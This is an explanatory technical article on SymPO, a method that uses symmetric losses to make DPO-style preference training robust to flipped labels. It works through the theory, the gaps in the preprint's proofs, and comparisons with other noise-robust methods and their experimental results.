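# SymPO: Symmetric Losses for Learning from Flipped Preference Labels

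## How do flipped preference labels mislead a reward model?

Symmetric Preference Optimization (SymPO) is a method for training language models on human preferences when some of the recorded preferences are wrong. Developers use such methods after a model has learned to predict text, to make its answers more helpful or less harmful. People compare two answers to the same prompt and label the better one, and training pushes the model towards the kind of answer they preferred. Some labels are wrong because an annotator misread the question, clicked the wrong box, or believed a confident but false answer. How much damage a wrong label does depends on the formula that turns labels into rewards, and SymPO changes that formula.

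### From preference pairs to rewards

A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt, a₁ and a₂, and a label marking the better one. Comparisons are often easier to collect than scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used comparisons to train simulated robots and Atari players. Contractors compared video clips a second or two long and took three to five seconds per comparison on average.

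A reward model is a function r that gives each answer a score, trained so that preferred answers score higher. Getting from labels to scores takes an assumption about where labels come from, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(a₁ preferred to a₂) = σ(r(a₁) − r(a₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function.

The gap between two answers' rewards determines the probability that one is preferred, just as the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings determines the chance that one beats the other. Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance, a gap of 2.20 gives the higher-reward answer a 90% chance, and a gap of 6 gives it 99.8%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same number to every reward changes nothing. At a 90% preference, one label in ten favours the lower-reward answer even without flips, which are an additional source of noise.

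The reward model is trained to minimise the average logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−z)), where the margin z is the reward of the answer labelled as preferred minus the reward of the other. The loss is about 0.05 at a margin of 3, 0.69 at 0, and 3.05 at −3. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that minimising the average loss is maximum likelihood under the Bradley-Terry model. With unlimited unflipped labels, and every pair of answers compared, the best fit is the true reward plus a constant.

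### RLHF and DPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, called the policy π, to maximise the expected fitted reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between π and a fixed starting model, the reference policy π_ref. The divergence measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are, so a larger β keeps π closer to π_ref.

This problem has an exact solution, in which π(a) is proportional to π_ref(a) · e^(r(a)/β). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved that equation for the reward:

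r(a) = β log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) + β log Z.

Here Z is a normalising constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it cancels whenever one reward is subtracted from another. What remains, β log(π(a)/π_ref(a)), is the implicit reward. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) puts it straight into the logistic loss and skips the separate reward model. For a pair in which a₁ carries the preferred label, the loss is

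−log σ(β log(π(a₁)/π_ref(a₁)) − β log(π(a₂)/π_ref(a₂))).

In their standard forms, RLHF and DPO use the same loss and make the same assumption about labels, so they share a weakness, which is visible in the DPO update. Each step raises the probability of the answer labelled as preferred and lowers that of the other, with a weight of σ(−z). The weight is 0.05 when the implicit rewards agree with the label by a margin of 3, and 0.95 when they disagree by the same amount. This is sensible if the labels are right, because training concentrates on the policy's mistakes. But once the policy has learned the correct order for a pair, a flipped label on that pair gets nearly full weight.

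### Reward modelling as classification

Reward models can be trained with losses other than the logistic loss. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats reward modelling as binary classification, the task of sorting inputs into two classes. Under this view, several known methods differ only in their loss. DPO uses the logistic loss, SLiC uses the hinge loss max(0, 1 − z), and IPO uses a squared loss.

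The SymPO preprint, *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), starts from the same view. The input is the ordered pair (a₁, a₂), and the label y is +1 if a₁ is the better answer and −1 if a₂ is. The score is the difference in reward, r(a₁) − r(a₂), and the margin is the label times the score. The risk is the expected loss over the distribution of pairs and labels, and the goal of training is to find the reward function that minimizes it.

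Swapping the two answers in a preference pair changes the sign of the label, since "the first is better" becomes "the second is better". The score changes sign too, so the margin and the loss stay the same. Ordinary classification data, such as labeled photographs, have no equivalent swap.

### Kinds of wrong label

Under symmetric noise, every label flips with the same probability ε, regardless of the pair or its true label. For example, an annotator who misclicks at random on 5% of pairs produces symmetric noise.

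Asymmetric noise has two error rates, one for pairs whose first answer is truly better and one for pairs whose second answer is. For example, a tired annotator who leans towards whichever answer appears first makes few errors when the first answer is better and many when the second is. Nishimori and colleagues give the example of an annotator who favours GPT-4's answers over an older model's regardless of quality. This fits the definition only if GPT-4's answer always appears in the same position. If the positions are shuffled, the chance of an error depends on the particular pair, because it depends on which model wrote which answer.

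Such noise is instance-dependent, meaning its rate varies between pairs. Two long answers that differ in a single detail are more likely to be mislabelled than a good answer paired with gibberish. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) give each pair its own flip probability, which they estimate from the answers' lengths, how predictable their text is under a language model, and their implicit rewards. Some errors are also systematic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists biases towards longer answers and towards fluent but wrong ones.

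Annotators can also have a reason to flip labels deliberately. A contractor who wants a model to praise some product could reverse the labels on every pair that mentions it, making the flip probability 1 on those pairs and 0 elsewhere. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed that when many people's labels train one reward model, a person can sometimes pull the result towards their own taste by misreporting their preferences.

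The rate of wrong labels in preference data is hard to determine. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite work that estimates the noise rate in HH-RLHF, a popular dataset from Anthropic, at above 25%. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked for annotators who contradict themselves. In the PRISM dataset, the median annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they had rated. This isn't a flip rate, because the prompts in each pair were similar but not identical, but it makes a flip rate near zero hard to believe.

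### Flips shrink the rewards

Suppose people truly prefer one answer to another with probability p, and labels flip with probability ε. The share of recorded labels in favour of the better answer is then

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

For a single pair, the logistic loss is lowest when the reward gap equals log(q/(1 − q)), where q is the recorded share of labels favoring the better answer. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) derive this result for DPO in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*. If the true share is p = 0.9 and the flip rate is ε = 0.3, the recorded share is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, and the fitted gap falls from log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to log(0.66/0.34) = 0.66. (The share and the gap match by coincidence.) In RLHF with β = 1, the correct gap would multiply the reference policy's odds of the better answer over the worse by 9, but the shrunken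 gap multiplies them by about 1.9.

More labels don't help, because the share would still be 0.66 with unlimited labels. Also, q cannot exceed 1 − ε, however strong the true preference, so at ε = 0.3 no single pair can support a gap above log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. Flipping therefore shrinks large gaps by a greater proportion than small ones.

Christiano and colleagues had already observed in 2017 that human error does not fall to zero as the reward difference grows, although the plain Bradley-Terry model implies that it does. They assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random. A random answer is wrong half the time, so this amounts to symmetric noise with ε = 0.05.

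Shrinkage alone might be tolerable. As long as ε is below one half, q stays on the same side of one half as p, so a pair considered by itself keeps its order. For a family of losses that includes DPO's, Im and Li proved the stronger result that the share of new pairs the trained model gets wrong stays near zero until the flip rate comes close to one half. Their proof assumes that the two kinds of example form separate clusters that are far enough apart, that the sample is large, and that training runs for a limited number of steps.

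### When the order itself goes wrong

A reward model gives each answer a single reward that it uses in every comparison, so it can't fit each pair separately. The following made-up example has four answers to one prompt, with true rewards a = 6.5, b = 6, m = 3 and c = 0. Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and then flip with probability ε = 0.1. The last column gives the reward gap that minimizes the expected logistic loss on that pair alone.

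| Pair | True gap | True preference | Recorded share | Best gap for the pair alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over c | 6.5 | 0.998 | 0.899 | 2.18 |
| b over c | 6.0 | 0.998 | 0.898 | 2.18 |
| a over m | 3.5 | 0.971 | 0.877 | 1.96 |
| b over m | 3.0 | 0.953 | 0.862 | 1.83 |
| m over c | 3.0 | 0.953 | 0.862 | 1.83 |
| a over b | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.598 | 0.40 |

The reward model can still rank answers wrongly even though every row has the right sign. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are of a with c, b with m, and m with c. These three pairs link the four answers in a chain, so the reward model can match all three gaps at once. It puts a about 2.18 above c. It also puts b 1.8325 above m and m 1.8325 above c, so b is about 3.67 above c. This places b roughly 1.5 above a, although a is the better answer. Collecting more labels in the same proportions makes the wrong order more certain.

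Flipped Bradley-Terry probabilities no longer fit any set of reward differences. If b's reward is 3 above m's and m's is 3 above c's, then without flips a direct comparison of b with c gives a gap of 6. With a flip rate of ε = 0.1, the direct comparison gives 2.18 but the two comparisons through m add up to 3.67, and no choice of rewards can satisfy both. This happens because a single comparison can now support a gap of at most 2.20. As a result, a's lead over c, measured in one comparison, loses two thirds of its size, while b's lead, measured in two smaller steps, loses much less.

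No rewards fit all the pairs perfectly, so minimizing the logistic loss gives a compromise dominated by the most frequent pairs. Even if each of the three neglected pairs supplies 1% of the comparisons, b's reward is still about 1.0 above a's. If all six pairs are equally common, the order is correct. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that with uniformly sampled pairs and unlimited data, the logistic fit (with a small penalty on large rewards) ranks answers by their average chance of winning. Symmetric flips move all those averages towards one half by the same rule, so their order doesn't change. b therefore ranks above a only when there are both flips and uneven sampling.

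Published examples show the same sensitivity when the misfit has other causes. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025), the policy is too limited to represent the true rewards. DPO ranked the best of three answers last when the three pairs were compared 5, 5 and 50 times, but the failure disappeared when each pair was compared 10 times. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), the data pools users who want different things. Raising one answer's share of the samples from 0.02 to 0.04 changed which of the other two answers DPO preferred, and the problem persists even with infinite data that covers every answer.

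The chain above does not show how often flipped labels reverse an order in practice. HH-RLHF has two answers per prompt, and the version of UltraFeedback used in the SymPO experiments keeps two out of four, so such a chain cannot form within a single prompt in either dataset. It would have to run across prompts, through whatever features lead the reward model to give different answers similar scores.

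### The SymPO proposal

SymPO keeps DPO's implicit reward but replaces the logistic loss with a symmetric one, for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is the same at every margin z. Soichiro Nishimori, Yu-Jie Zhang, Thanawat Lodkaew and Masashi Sugiyama, of the University of Tokyo and the Japanese research institute RIKEN, posted the preprint on 30 May 2025. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in 2026 as *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, dropping "Robust" from the preprint's title. The new abstract devotes more space to asymmetric noise and is more specific about the experiments. It describes SymPO's performance under high noise as "competitive or higher" compared with existing robust methods.

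## Why does a symmetric loss keep the ranking, and when does the proof fail?

A flipped label changes the sign of the margin, so the pair adds ℓ(−z) to the risk instead of ℓ(z). With a symmetric loss, these two values sum to a constant K for every z, which makes the effect of random flips easy to calculate. The SymPO preprint considers three such losses.

| Loss | ℓ(z) | K | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
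| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^z) | 1 | Approaches 0 as z grows, without reaching it |
| Ramp | 1/2 − z/2, kept between 0 and 1 | 1 | 0, at every margin of 1 or more |
| Unhinged | 1 − z | 2 | None, since it falls without limit |

### What random flips do to the risk

Take a pair whose margin under the correct label is z. Under symmetric noise its expected loss is

(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z) = (1 − ε)ℓ(z) + ε(K − ℓ(z)) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + εK.

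Averaging over all pairs gives

noisy risk = (1 − 2ε) × clean risk + εK,

where the clean risk is the risk under unflipped labels. For example, the sigmoid loss is 0.119 at a margin of 2 and 0.881 at −2. With ε = 0.3, the direct average is 0.7 × 0.119 + 0.3 × 0.881 = 0.348, and the identity gives 0.4 × 0.119 + 0.3 = 0.348.

If ε is below one half, the multiplier 1 − 2ε is positive, so whichever of two reward functions has the lower clean risk also has the lower noisy risk. We can therefore tell which has the lower clean risk by comparing their noisy risks, without knowing ε.

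The logistic loss isn't symmetric, because ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) rises from 1.39 at a margin of 0 to 6.00 at a margin of 6. Flipped labels therefore add a term that grows with the reward gap, which is why they shrink large gaps so much under DPO.

Even with a symmetric loss, flipped labels make good and bad reward functions harder to tell apart. At ε = 0.4, every difference in risk shrinks to a fifth of its size with clean labels. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of pairs, so detecting the same difference takes roughly 25 times as many pairs.

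### The classification results behind SymPO

The identity comes from work on classification with wrong labels. In *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) proved that the noisy and clean risks rank all scoring functions identically, for any data and any flip rate below one half, if and only if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is constant. They credit the "if" half to earlier work by Manwani and Sastry.

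SymPO also proves that any reasonable loss, including the logistic loss, is robust to flipped labels when a model can set the score of every input freely. This is why DPO keeps the right order on a single pair. A reward model that covers many overlapping pairs can't set its scores as freely.

Van Rooyen and colleagues showed that the unhinged loss is the only convex symmetric loss, up to scaling and shifting. The sigmoid and ramp losses are symmetric but not convex, so they lack the guarantee a convex loss gives for a linear model, that every local minimum is a global one.

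*On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) proved a similar identity for ranking, where the score is the difference between two items' scores, as in reward modelling. Sugiyama also co-wrote the SymPO paper. In one of the 2019 paper's tests, on the spambase dataset, 65% of the items labelled positive and 45% of those labelled negative were truly positive. Balanced accuracy was 80.9% with the sigmoid loss, 84.1% with the unhinged loss and 72.6% with the logistic loss.

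The sigmoid loss's upper limit caps the harm from any one wrong label, but that alone doesn't seem to explain its advantage. The savage loss also has an upper limit but isn't symmetric, and it scored only 73.6%. The unhinged loss did badly in some tests with convolutional networks, possibly because it has no lower limit.

SymPO applies a symmetric loss to DPO's implicit rewards. For a pair in which a₁ carries the preferred label, the policy π minimises the average of

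ℓ(β log(π(a₁)/π_ref(a₁)) − β log(π(a₂)/π_ref(a₂))).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the implicit rewards determine a probability for the recorded label. DPO minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, which has no upper limit, while SymPO with the sigmoid loss minimises one minus the probability, which never exceeds 1.

### From labels to a ranking

The identity guarantees only that flips don't change which reward function has the lowest expected loss. To determine whether that function also ranks answers correctly, Nishimori and colleagues use the notion of a calibrated loss. A loss is calibrated if, for any single pair considered alone, the score with the lowest expected loss favours the answer people prefer more often.

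Let η be the probability that people prefer a₁, and s the score r(a₁) − r(a₂). For a symmetric loss the expected loss is

ηℓ(s) + (1 − η)ℓ(−s) = (2η − 1)ℓ(s) + (1 − η)K.

When η is above one half, the best s is wherever ℓ is lowest. Charoenphakdee and colleagues proved that a symmetric loss is calibrated exactly when it gets lower at positive scores than at any score of zero or below. All three losses in the table meet this condition.

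The preprint's theorem is that any calibrated loss produces a rank-preserving reward, meaning one that puts every two answers in the same order as the true reward. It makes these assumptions:

- People choose the answer with the higher true reward more than half the time.
- Every pair of answers has some chance of appearing in the data.
- Training finds the lowest risk over the whole distribution, which takes unlimited data and a model that can represent any reward function.

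The theorem is too broad as stated. The logistic loss is calibrated, and the earlier example with answers a, b, m and c meets the assumptions, yet the loss ranks b above a when three of the pairs are rare. The proof fails because it relies on a classification result that assumes the model can give any pair any score, whereas a reward model can only score a pair by the difference between its two answers' rewards.

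*The asymptotics of ranking algorithms* (2012) had already shown that many common convex losses on pairs can miss the correct ranking even when there is little noise and the ranking is easy to find. Charoenphakdee and colleagues built a symmetric, calibrated loss that also fails. It equals 0 at a margin of 1, 1 at a margin of −1, and one half everywhere else. With three items, the best gap for each pair alone is 1, but two gaps of 1 add up to 2, so the three pairs can't all have their best gap. The lowest risk comes from tying two items that should be ranked differently.

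A short argument repairs the theorem for the sigmoid and ramp losses. Multiplying all the true rewards by a large number widens every gap between a better and a worse answer, so the loss on every pair approaches its minimum at the same time (or reaches it, with the ramp loss). Any reward function that ties or reverses a pair therefore has a higher risk. In the four-answer example, the sigmoid loss keeps a above b as long as the two are sometimes compared directly, however rarely.

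But getting a rare pair wrong can raise the risk very little. If a and b make up 1% of comparisons and 59.8% of their labels favour a, a tie or reversal raises the risk by at least 0.01 × 0.196 × 0.5, or about 0.001. The proof guarantees the right order only if training gets closer than that to the lowest possible risk.

The repair doesn't work for the unhinged loss. Its risk falls without limit as rewards grow, so it has a best reward function only if the rewards are capped. Each answer then goes to the upper cap if it wins more often than it loses, and to the lower cap if it loses more often. Suppose 48% of comparisons are of a with b, 48% are of m with c, and the other four pairs have 1% each. Then b mostly loses and goes to the lower cap, while m mostly wins and goes to the upper cap. This order is wrong, because the true rewards are 6 for b and 3 for m. The identity guarantees only that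 the order is the same with and without flips.

### From a ranking to a better policy

The last step is to show that a rank-preserving reward leads to a policy with a higher average true reward than the reference policy. Let w(a) = π(a)/π_ref(a), the factor by which training changes an answer's probability. The average of w under the reference policy is 1, because the new probabilities sum to 1. It follows that

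E_π[r_true] − E_ref[r_true] = E_ref[w · r_true] − E_ref[w] · E_ref[r_true] = Cov_ref(w, r_true).

The improvement is the covariance between an answer's true reward and w, the factor by which its probability changes. In RLHF, w rises with the fitted reward. In SymPO, the implicit reward is β log w, so w rises with that reward too. In both cases, if the reward preserves the true ranking, an answer with a higher true reward also has a higher w.

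The covariance is half the average product of two differences, in true reward and in w, between two answers drawn independently from the reference policy. These differences then never have opposite signs, so the covariance is positive as long as at least two answers have different true rewards and the reference policy gives every answer nonzero probability.

For instance, a reference policy that picks a, b, m and c equally often has an average true reward of 3.875. If training multiplies their probabilities by 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4, the average rises to 5.0.

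This guarantee gives no minimum size for the improvement, and a policy can improve without a correct ranking. In the four-answer example with the rare pairs left out, the logistic loss reverses a and b, but RLHF with β = 1 and the same reference policy would still turn the fitted rewards into a policy with an average true reward of 5.63. The theorem therefore shows that SymPO beats the model it started from, but not that it beats DPO.

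### What the symmetric loss gives up

A symmetric loss discards the strength of a preference. Charoenphakdee and colleagues proved that for a calibrated symmetric loss, the best score on a single input depends only on whether η is above or below one half, so a 51% preference and a 99% preference have the same best score. With the logistic loss, the best reward gap is 0.04 for the first and 4.60 for the second, so the probabilities can be recovered from the rewards.

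*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) gives sampling-based optimisation as a case where the order of the rewards is enough. If a system generates twenty answers and returns the one with the highest reward, the sizes of the gaps between rewards make no difference. They matter in RLHF, where training balances extra reward against distance from the reference policy.

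β has less control over how far the policy moves in SymPO than in DPO. With unlimited data, DPO's loss is lowest at a finite gap in implicit reward between two answers, and dividing that gap by β gives the change in their log odds. SymPO's sigmoid loss keeps falling as the gaps grow, whatever the value of β. With a finite set of answers, the policy that minimizes it always gives the best answer, even if the runner-up is almost as good. How far the policy moves in practice then depends on the learning rate and when training stops.

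The ramp loss on a pair reaches zero only when the implicit rewards differ by at least 1. A difference that large multiplies the odds of the better answer over the worse by at least e^(1/β). At β = 0.1, the value in the SymPO experiments, that factor is about 22,000, even when the better answer is preferred only 51% of the time. DPO's ideal factor for the same preference and β is about 1.5.

In practice, the contrast with DPO is smaller. Preference datasets usually contain one label per pair, and the logistic loss on a single label also keeps falling as the margin grows, so DPO too relies partly on training stopping early.

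### Is asymmetric noise the same as symmetric noise?

So far every label has had the same chance of flipping. Nishimori and colleagues also claim that, for reward modelling, asymmetric noise is equivalent to symmetric noise. The flip probability is εp when the correct label favours the first answer and εn when it favours the second, and both are below one half. As before, s is r(a₁) − r(a₂).

If the correct label favours the first answer, the clean loss is ℓ(s) and the expected noisy loss is (1 − 2εp)ℓ(s) + εpK. If it favours the second, the clean loss is ℓ(−s) and the expected noisy loss is (1 − 2εn)ℓ(−s) + εnK. Replacing ℓ(−s) with K − ℓ(s) where needed, both cases fit a single formula:

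noisy risk = (1 − εp − εn) × clean risk + (εn − εp) × E[ℓ(r(a₁) − r(a₂))] + εpK.

The middle term causes the problem. If every pair is equally likely to appear in either order, ℓ(s) and ℓ(−s) average to K/2, so the term is constant and the noise acts like symmetric noise with a flip rate halfway between εp and εn. Otherwise, the term generally depends on the rewards, and when εn is larger than εp, it favours answers that tend to come first.

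Suppose answer a always comes first and people truly prefer b 60% of the time. The annotator never errs when a is better (εp = 0) but flips 40% of the labels that should favour b (εn = 0.4). Then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 64% of the recorded labels favour a, so a symmetric loss ranks a above b. If the order were random, a's share would be 64% when it came first and 24% when it came second. The average would be 44%, so the loss would rank b above a.

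The ranking can reverse even when *b* is clearly preferred. With these error rates and *a* always first, *a* comes out ahead whenever the true preference for *b* is below about 83%.

The preprint's proof swaps the two answers, together with their label, in a random half of the pairs. This is harmless because it leaves every margin unchanged. After the swap, the average flip rate is the same for both labels, and the preprint concludes from this that the noise is symmetric. But symmetric noise also requires the flip rate to be the same whichever answer is better, and swapping answers after the annotator has labeled them cannot make it so. Symmetric noise at the example's average flip rate of 24% would make answer *a* the preferred one in about 45% of the recorded labels, but it is preferred in 64%.

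This objection applies to the preprint's lemma, which would be correct if it also assumed that annotators see each pair in random order. The abstract of the 2026 journal version by Nishimori and colleagues still states that asymmetric noise "can be effectively treated as symmetric noise", without mentioning any condition on the order.

Randomising the order of the two answers is easy when collecting labels, but it doesn't fix the problem in the preprint's example of an annotator who favours GPT-4. If a is GPT-4's answer and should get 40% of the labels, an annotator who flips 40% of the labels that should favour b gives a 64% of the labels in either order. The preprint's theory excludes such instance-dependent noise, and its closing section lists it as future work.

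The repaired argument for the sigmoid and ramp losses still applies to some of the excluded instance-dependent noise, given full coverage and unlimited data. Suppose the flip rate is 45% on some pairs and 5% on others, but within each pair it doesn't depend on which answer the correct label favours. Most of the recorded labels for each pair are then still correct, so the argument holds.

But the simple risk identity no longer holds, because noisier pairs now get less weight. A model too limited to rank every pair correctly may therefore learn a different ranking than it would from clean labels. Xu and colleagues' pair-by-pair method addresses this kind of noise with an iterative algorithm that works with both RLHF and DPO.

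## How does SymPO compare with other noise-robust methods?

The proofs are about the reward function with the lowest risk, but training moves toward it a few labels at a time. The gradient for each label raises that label's margin, with a weight equal to the steepness of the loss at that margin. Comparing these weights shows how each method treats a label that contradicts the policy's ranking.

### How hard each label pushes

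The sigmoid loss multiplies DPO's weight of σ(−z) by σ(z), the label's probability under the implicit rewards. At a margin of 3 this barely changes the weight, but at −3 it cuts the weight from 0.95 to 0.05. The ramp loss has a weight of one half at margins between −1 and 1 and zero elsewhere, so a label that the policy contradicts by a margin of more than 1 has no effect.

The weight depends only on the margin, so a flipped label and a correct one get the same weight if their margins are equal. Suppose a policy has learned from most of its data that longer answers are better, and is then trained on a correctly labeled pair in which the shorter answer is better. If the margin is −3, the sigmoid loss gives very little weight to the label that could have corrected the policy.

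This protection is also missing at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference policy. Every margin is then zero, so the sigmoid loss gives flipped and correct labels the same weight of 0.25. The correct labels outweigh the flipped ones at that stage only because there are more of them.

### Corrections that use the flip rate

Conservative DPO (cDPO) and robust DPO (rDPO) keep the logistic loss and adjust it using the flip rate ε. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, introduced rDPO and credit cDPO to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell. With L(z) for the logistic loss, the two losses are

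cDPO: (1 − ε)L(z) + εL(−z)

rDPO: [(1 − ε)L(z) − εL(−z)] / (1 − 2ε).

Since L(−z) = L(z) + z, the cDPO loss simplifies to L(z) + εz and the rDPO loss to L(z) − εz/(1 − 2ε), so the two methods adjust DPO in opposite directions.

cDPO makes the policy less confident. Its weight is σ(−z) − ε, which turns negative once the margin passes log((1 − ε)/ε), so the label then pulls the margin back down. But flips have already shrunk the reward gaps, and cDPO shrinks them again. In the earlier example of a 90% preference with 30% of labels flipped, the correct gap is 2.20, DPO's is 0.66 and cDPO's is 0.26.

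rDPO reverses the shrinkage. Averaged over random flips, its loss equals DPO's loss on the correct label, so with unlimited data it recovers the gap of 2.20. It does this without ignoring any label. Its weight is σ(−z) + ε/(1 − 2ε), and at ε = 0.3 a label contradicted by a margin of 3 gets a weight of 1.70. The extra push from flipped labels cancels against part of the extra push from correct ones.

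Chowdhury and colleagues proved that, for a simple class of policies and a reference policy that covers the relevant features well, the shortfall in expected reward is at most of order (1/(1 − 2ε))√(d/n), where d is the number of policy parameters and n the number of pairs. They assume that ε is known, and suggest tuning it by cross-validation in practice. A wrong value can do harm. In the same example, setting ε to 0.2 gives a gap of 1.19, but setting it to 0.35 implies a true preference of (0.66 − 0.35)/0.3, or 103%. No gap can produce a preference above 100%, so the loss falls without limit as the gap grows.

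SymPO avoids the problem because rDPO's correction does almost nothing to a symmetric loss. Replacing ℓ(−z) with K − ℓ(z) gives

[(1 − ε)ℓ(z) − ε(K − ℓ(z))] / (1 − 2ε) = [ℓ(z) − εK] / (1 − 2ε).

With randomly flipped labels, SymPO's expected loss is the original loss, shifted and rescaled, so the same reward function minimises it whatever the flip rate ε. However, SymPO does not recover the sizes of the rewards, while rDPO can if it is given the correct ε.

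### Two close relatives of the sigmoid loss

ROPO, short for Robust Preference Optimization, mixes the logistic and sigmoid losses. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, define its loss as

4α/(1 + α)² × L(z) + 4α²/(1 + α)² × σ(−z).

The setting α determines how much the sigmoid part of ROPO's loss dominates. Liang and colleagues use α = 14, which gives the logistic part a coefficient of 0.25 and the sigmoid part 3.48. ROPO can be used without knowing the flip rate, but the logistic part keeps a contradicted label from losing all its influence. As the margin falls, the label's weight settles at about a quarter of its maximum. Liang and colleagues keep the logistic part because the sigmoid loss alone drives every preference probability to 0 or 1. They suggest that softer probabilities could help avoid discrimination against minorities.

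The table compares the weights at ε = 0.3 and α = 14. Differences within a row matter more than differences between rows, because a higher learning rate can make up for a low overall weight.

| Method | Must be set, besides β | Weight at z = −3 | At z = 0 | At z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Nothing | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| cDPO | ε | 0.65 | 0.20 | −0.25 |
| rDPO | ε | 1.70 | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| ROPO loss | α | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
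| SymPO, sigmoid | Nothing | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| SymPO, ramp | Nothing | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

As α grows, ROPO's loss approaches four times the sigmoid loss. SymPO's sigmoid version is therefore ROPO's loss without the logistic part, and Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that ROPO's added term is symmetric. They mainly contribute the theory and the option to use other symmetric losses.

Dr. DPO is closer still. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, derived it from distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model on a whole family of distributions near the observed data. Its loss is

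−β′ log E[σ(z)^(1/β′)],

where E is the average over pairs and β′ is a new setting, separate from β. A small β′ plays down pairs that the policy contradicts, and a very large one gives back DPO. Wu and colleagues describe this as preparing for the worst case. The formula works the other way, however. Among nearby distributions it picks the one that fits the policy best, which is why it discounts suspicious labels.

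At β′ = 1, the loss becomes −log E[σ(z)]. The risk under SymPO's sigmoid loss is E[σ(−z)], which equals 1 − E[σ(z)]. Both are lowest where E[σ(z)] is highest, so the two methods have the same minimisers. In minibatch training, the logarithm divides each batch's gradient by that batch's average of σ(z), which changes only the size of the step. At any other β′, the loss being averaged is not symmetric, so the guarantee for symmetric losses doesn't apply.

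Dr. DPO appeared almost a year before SymPO. The SymPO preprint lists Dr. DPO as related work and notes that the method has an extra setting to tune, but does not include it in the experiments.

### SymPO's own tests

Nishimori and colleagues first trained reward models on pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset. The true reward for each image was its digit, and labels followed the Bradley-Terry model before any flips. They used 10,000 training pairs and measured how often the model gave the larger digit a higher reward on 1,000 test pairs, averaged over five runs.

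| Loss | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 89.8% | 73.9% | 58.3% |
| Hinge | 89.4% | 74.5% | 57.6% |
| Unhinged | 77.7% | 74.0% | 61.6% |
| Ramp | 92.2% | 86.8% | 70.8% |
| Sigmoid | 91.2% | 85.6% | 68.8% |

The ramp and sigmoid losses lose accuracy too, but much more slowly than the logistic loss. Their small lead without flips makes sense because the Bradley-Terry model already makes about 9% of the labels favour the smaller digit. Symmetry alone is evidently not enough for high accuracy, since the unhinged loss is also symmetric but is the worst of the five on unflipped labels.

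The language model tests used Llama-3.2 3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and 20,000 training pairs from each of two datasets, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. The researchers first trained the model to imitate the preferred answers, then trained it on the pairs for one pass. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the model's answer to each of 1,024 test prompts was more helpful than a reference answer. The win rates below average ten sets of generated answers, with standard deviations of roughly 1 to 2 points.

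| Method | HH-RLHF, no added flips | HH-RLHF, 40% | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| cDPO | 84.3% | 79.7% | 60.2% | 54.4% |
| rDPO | 84.4% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 55.2% |
| ROPO loss | 86.3% | 81.2% | 62.9% | 58.4% |
| SymPO, ramp | 85.5% | 79.7% | 61.2% | 59.5% |
| SymPO, sigmoid | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

The sigmoid version of SymPO has the highest win rate on both datasets at 40% flips. Between no added flips and 40%, its lead over DPO grows from 3.0 to 5.2 points on UltraFeedback and from 1.3 to 2.5 points on HH-RLHF. More than half of the 5.2-point lead on UltraFeedback is therefore not due to resistance to the added flips. That part might come from resistance to errors already in the data, or from something else, such as how far each loss moves the policy at the same learning rate.

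SymPO has a smaller advantage over the ROPO loss. With 40% of labels flipped, the sigmoid version is ahead by 2.3 points on UltraFeedback and 0.9 points on HH-RLHF, though the HH-RLHF difference is not statistically significant. The ramp loss, which performed best on digits, does no better than DPO on HH-RLHF at the same flip rate.

The significance tests are also weaker than they look, because the ten seeds varied the generated answers, not the training. The tests therefore don't measure how much the result would change if the same method were trained again. In a later study of another method, win rates from three training runs at a 30% flip rate had a standard deviation of 2.9 points, which is larger than the sigmoid version's lead over ROPO.

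All the methods used the same β and learning rate, but β means something different for SymPO than for DPO. The experiments used one model and one AI judge. The judge was instructed to assess only helpfulness, although HH-RLHF also covers harmlessness. The preprint also doesn't report the reference policy's own win rate, which is odd because its theorem guarantees improvement over that policy.

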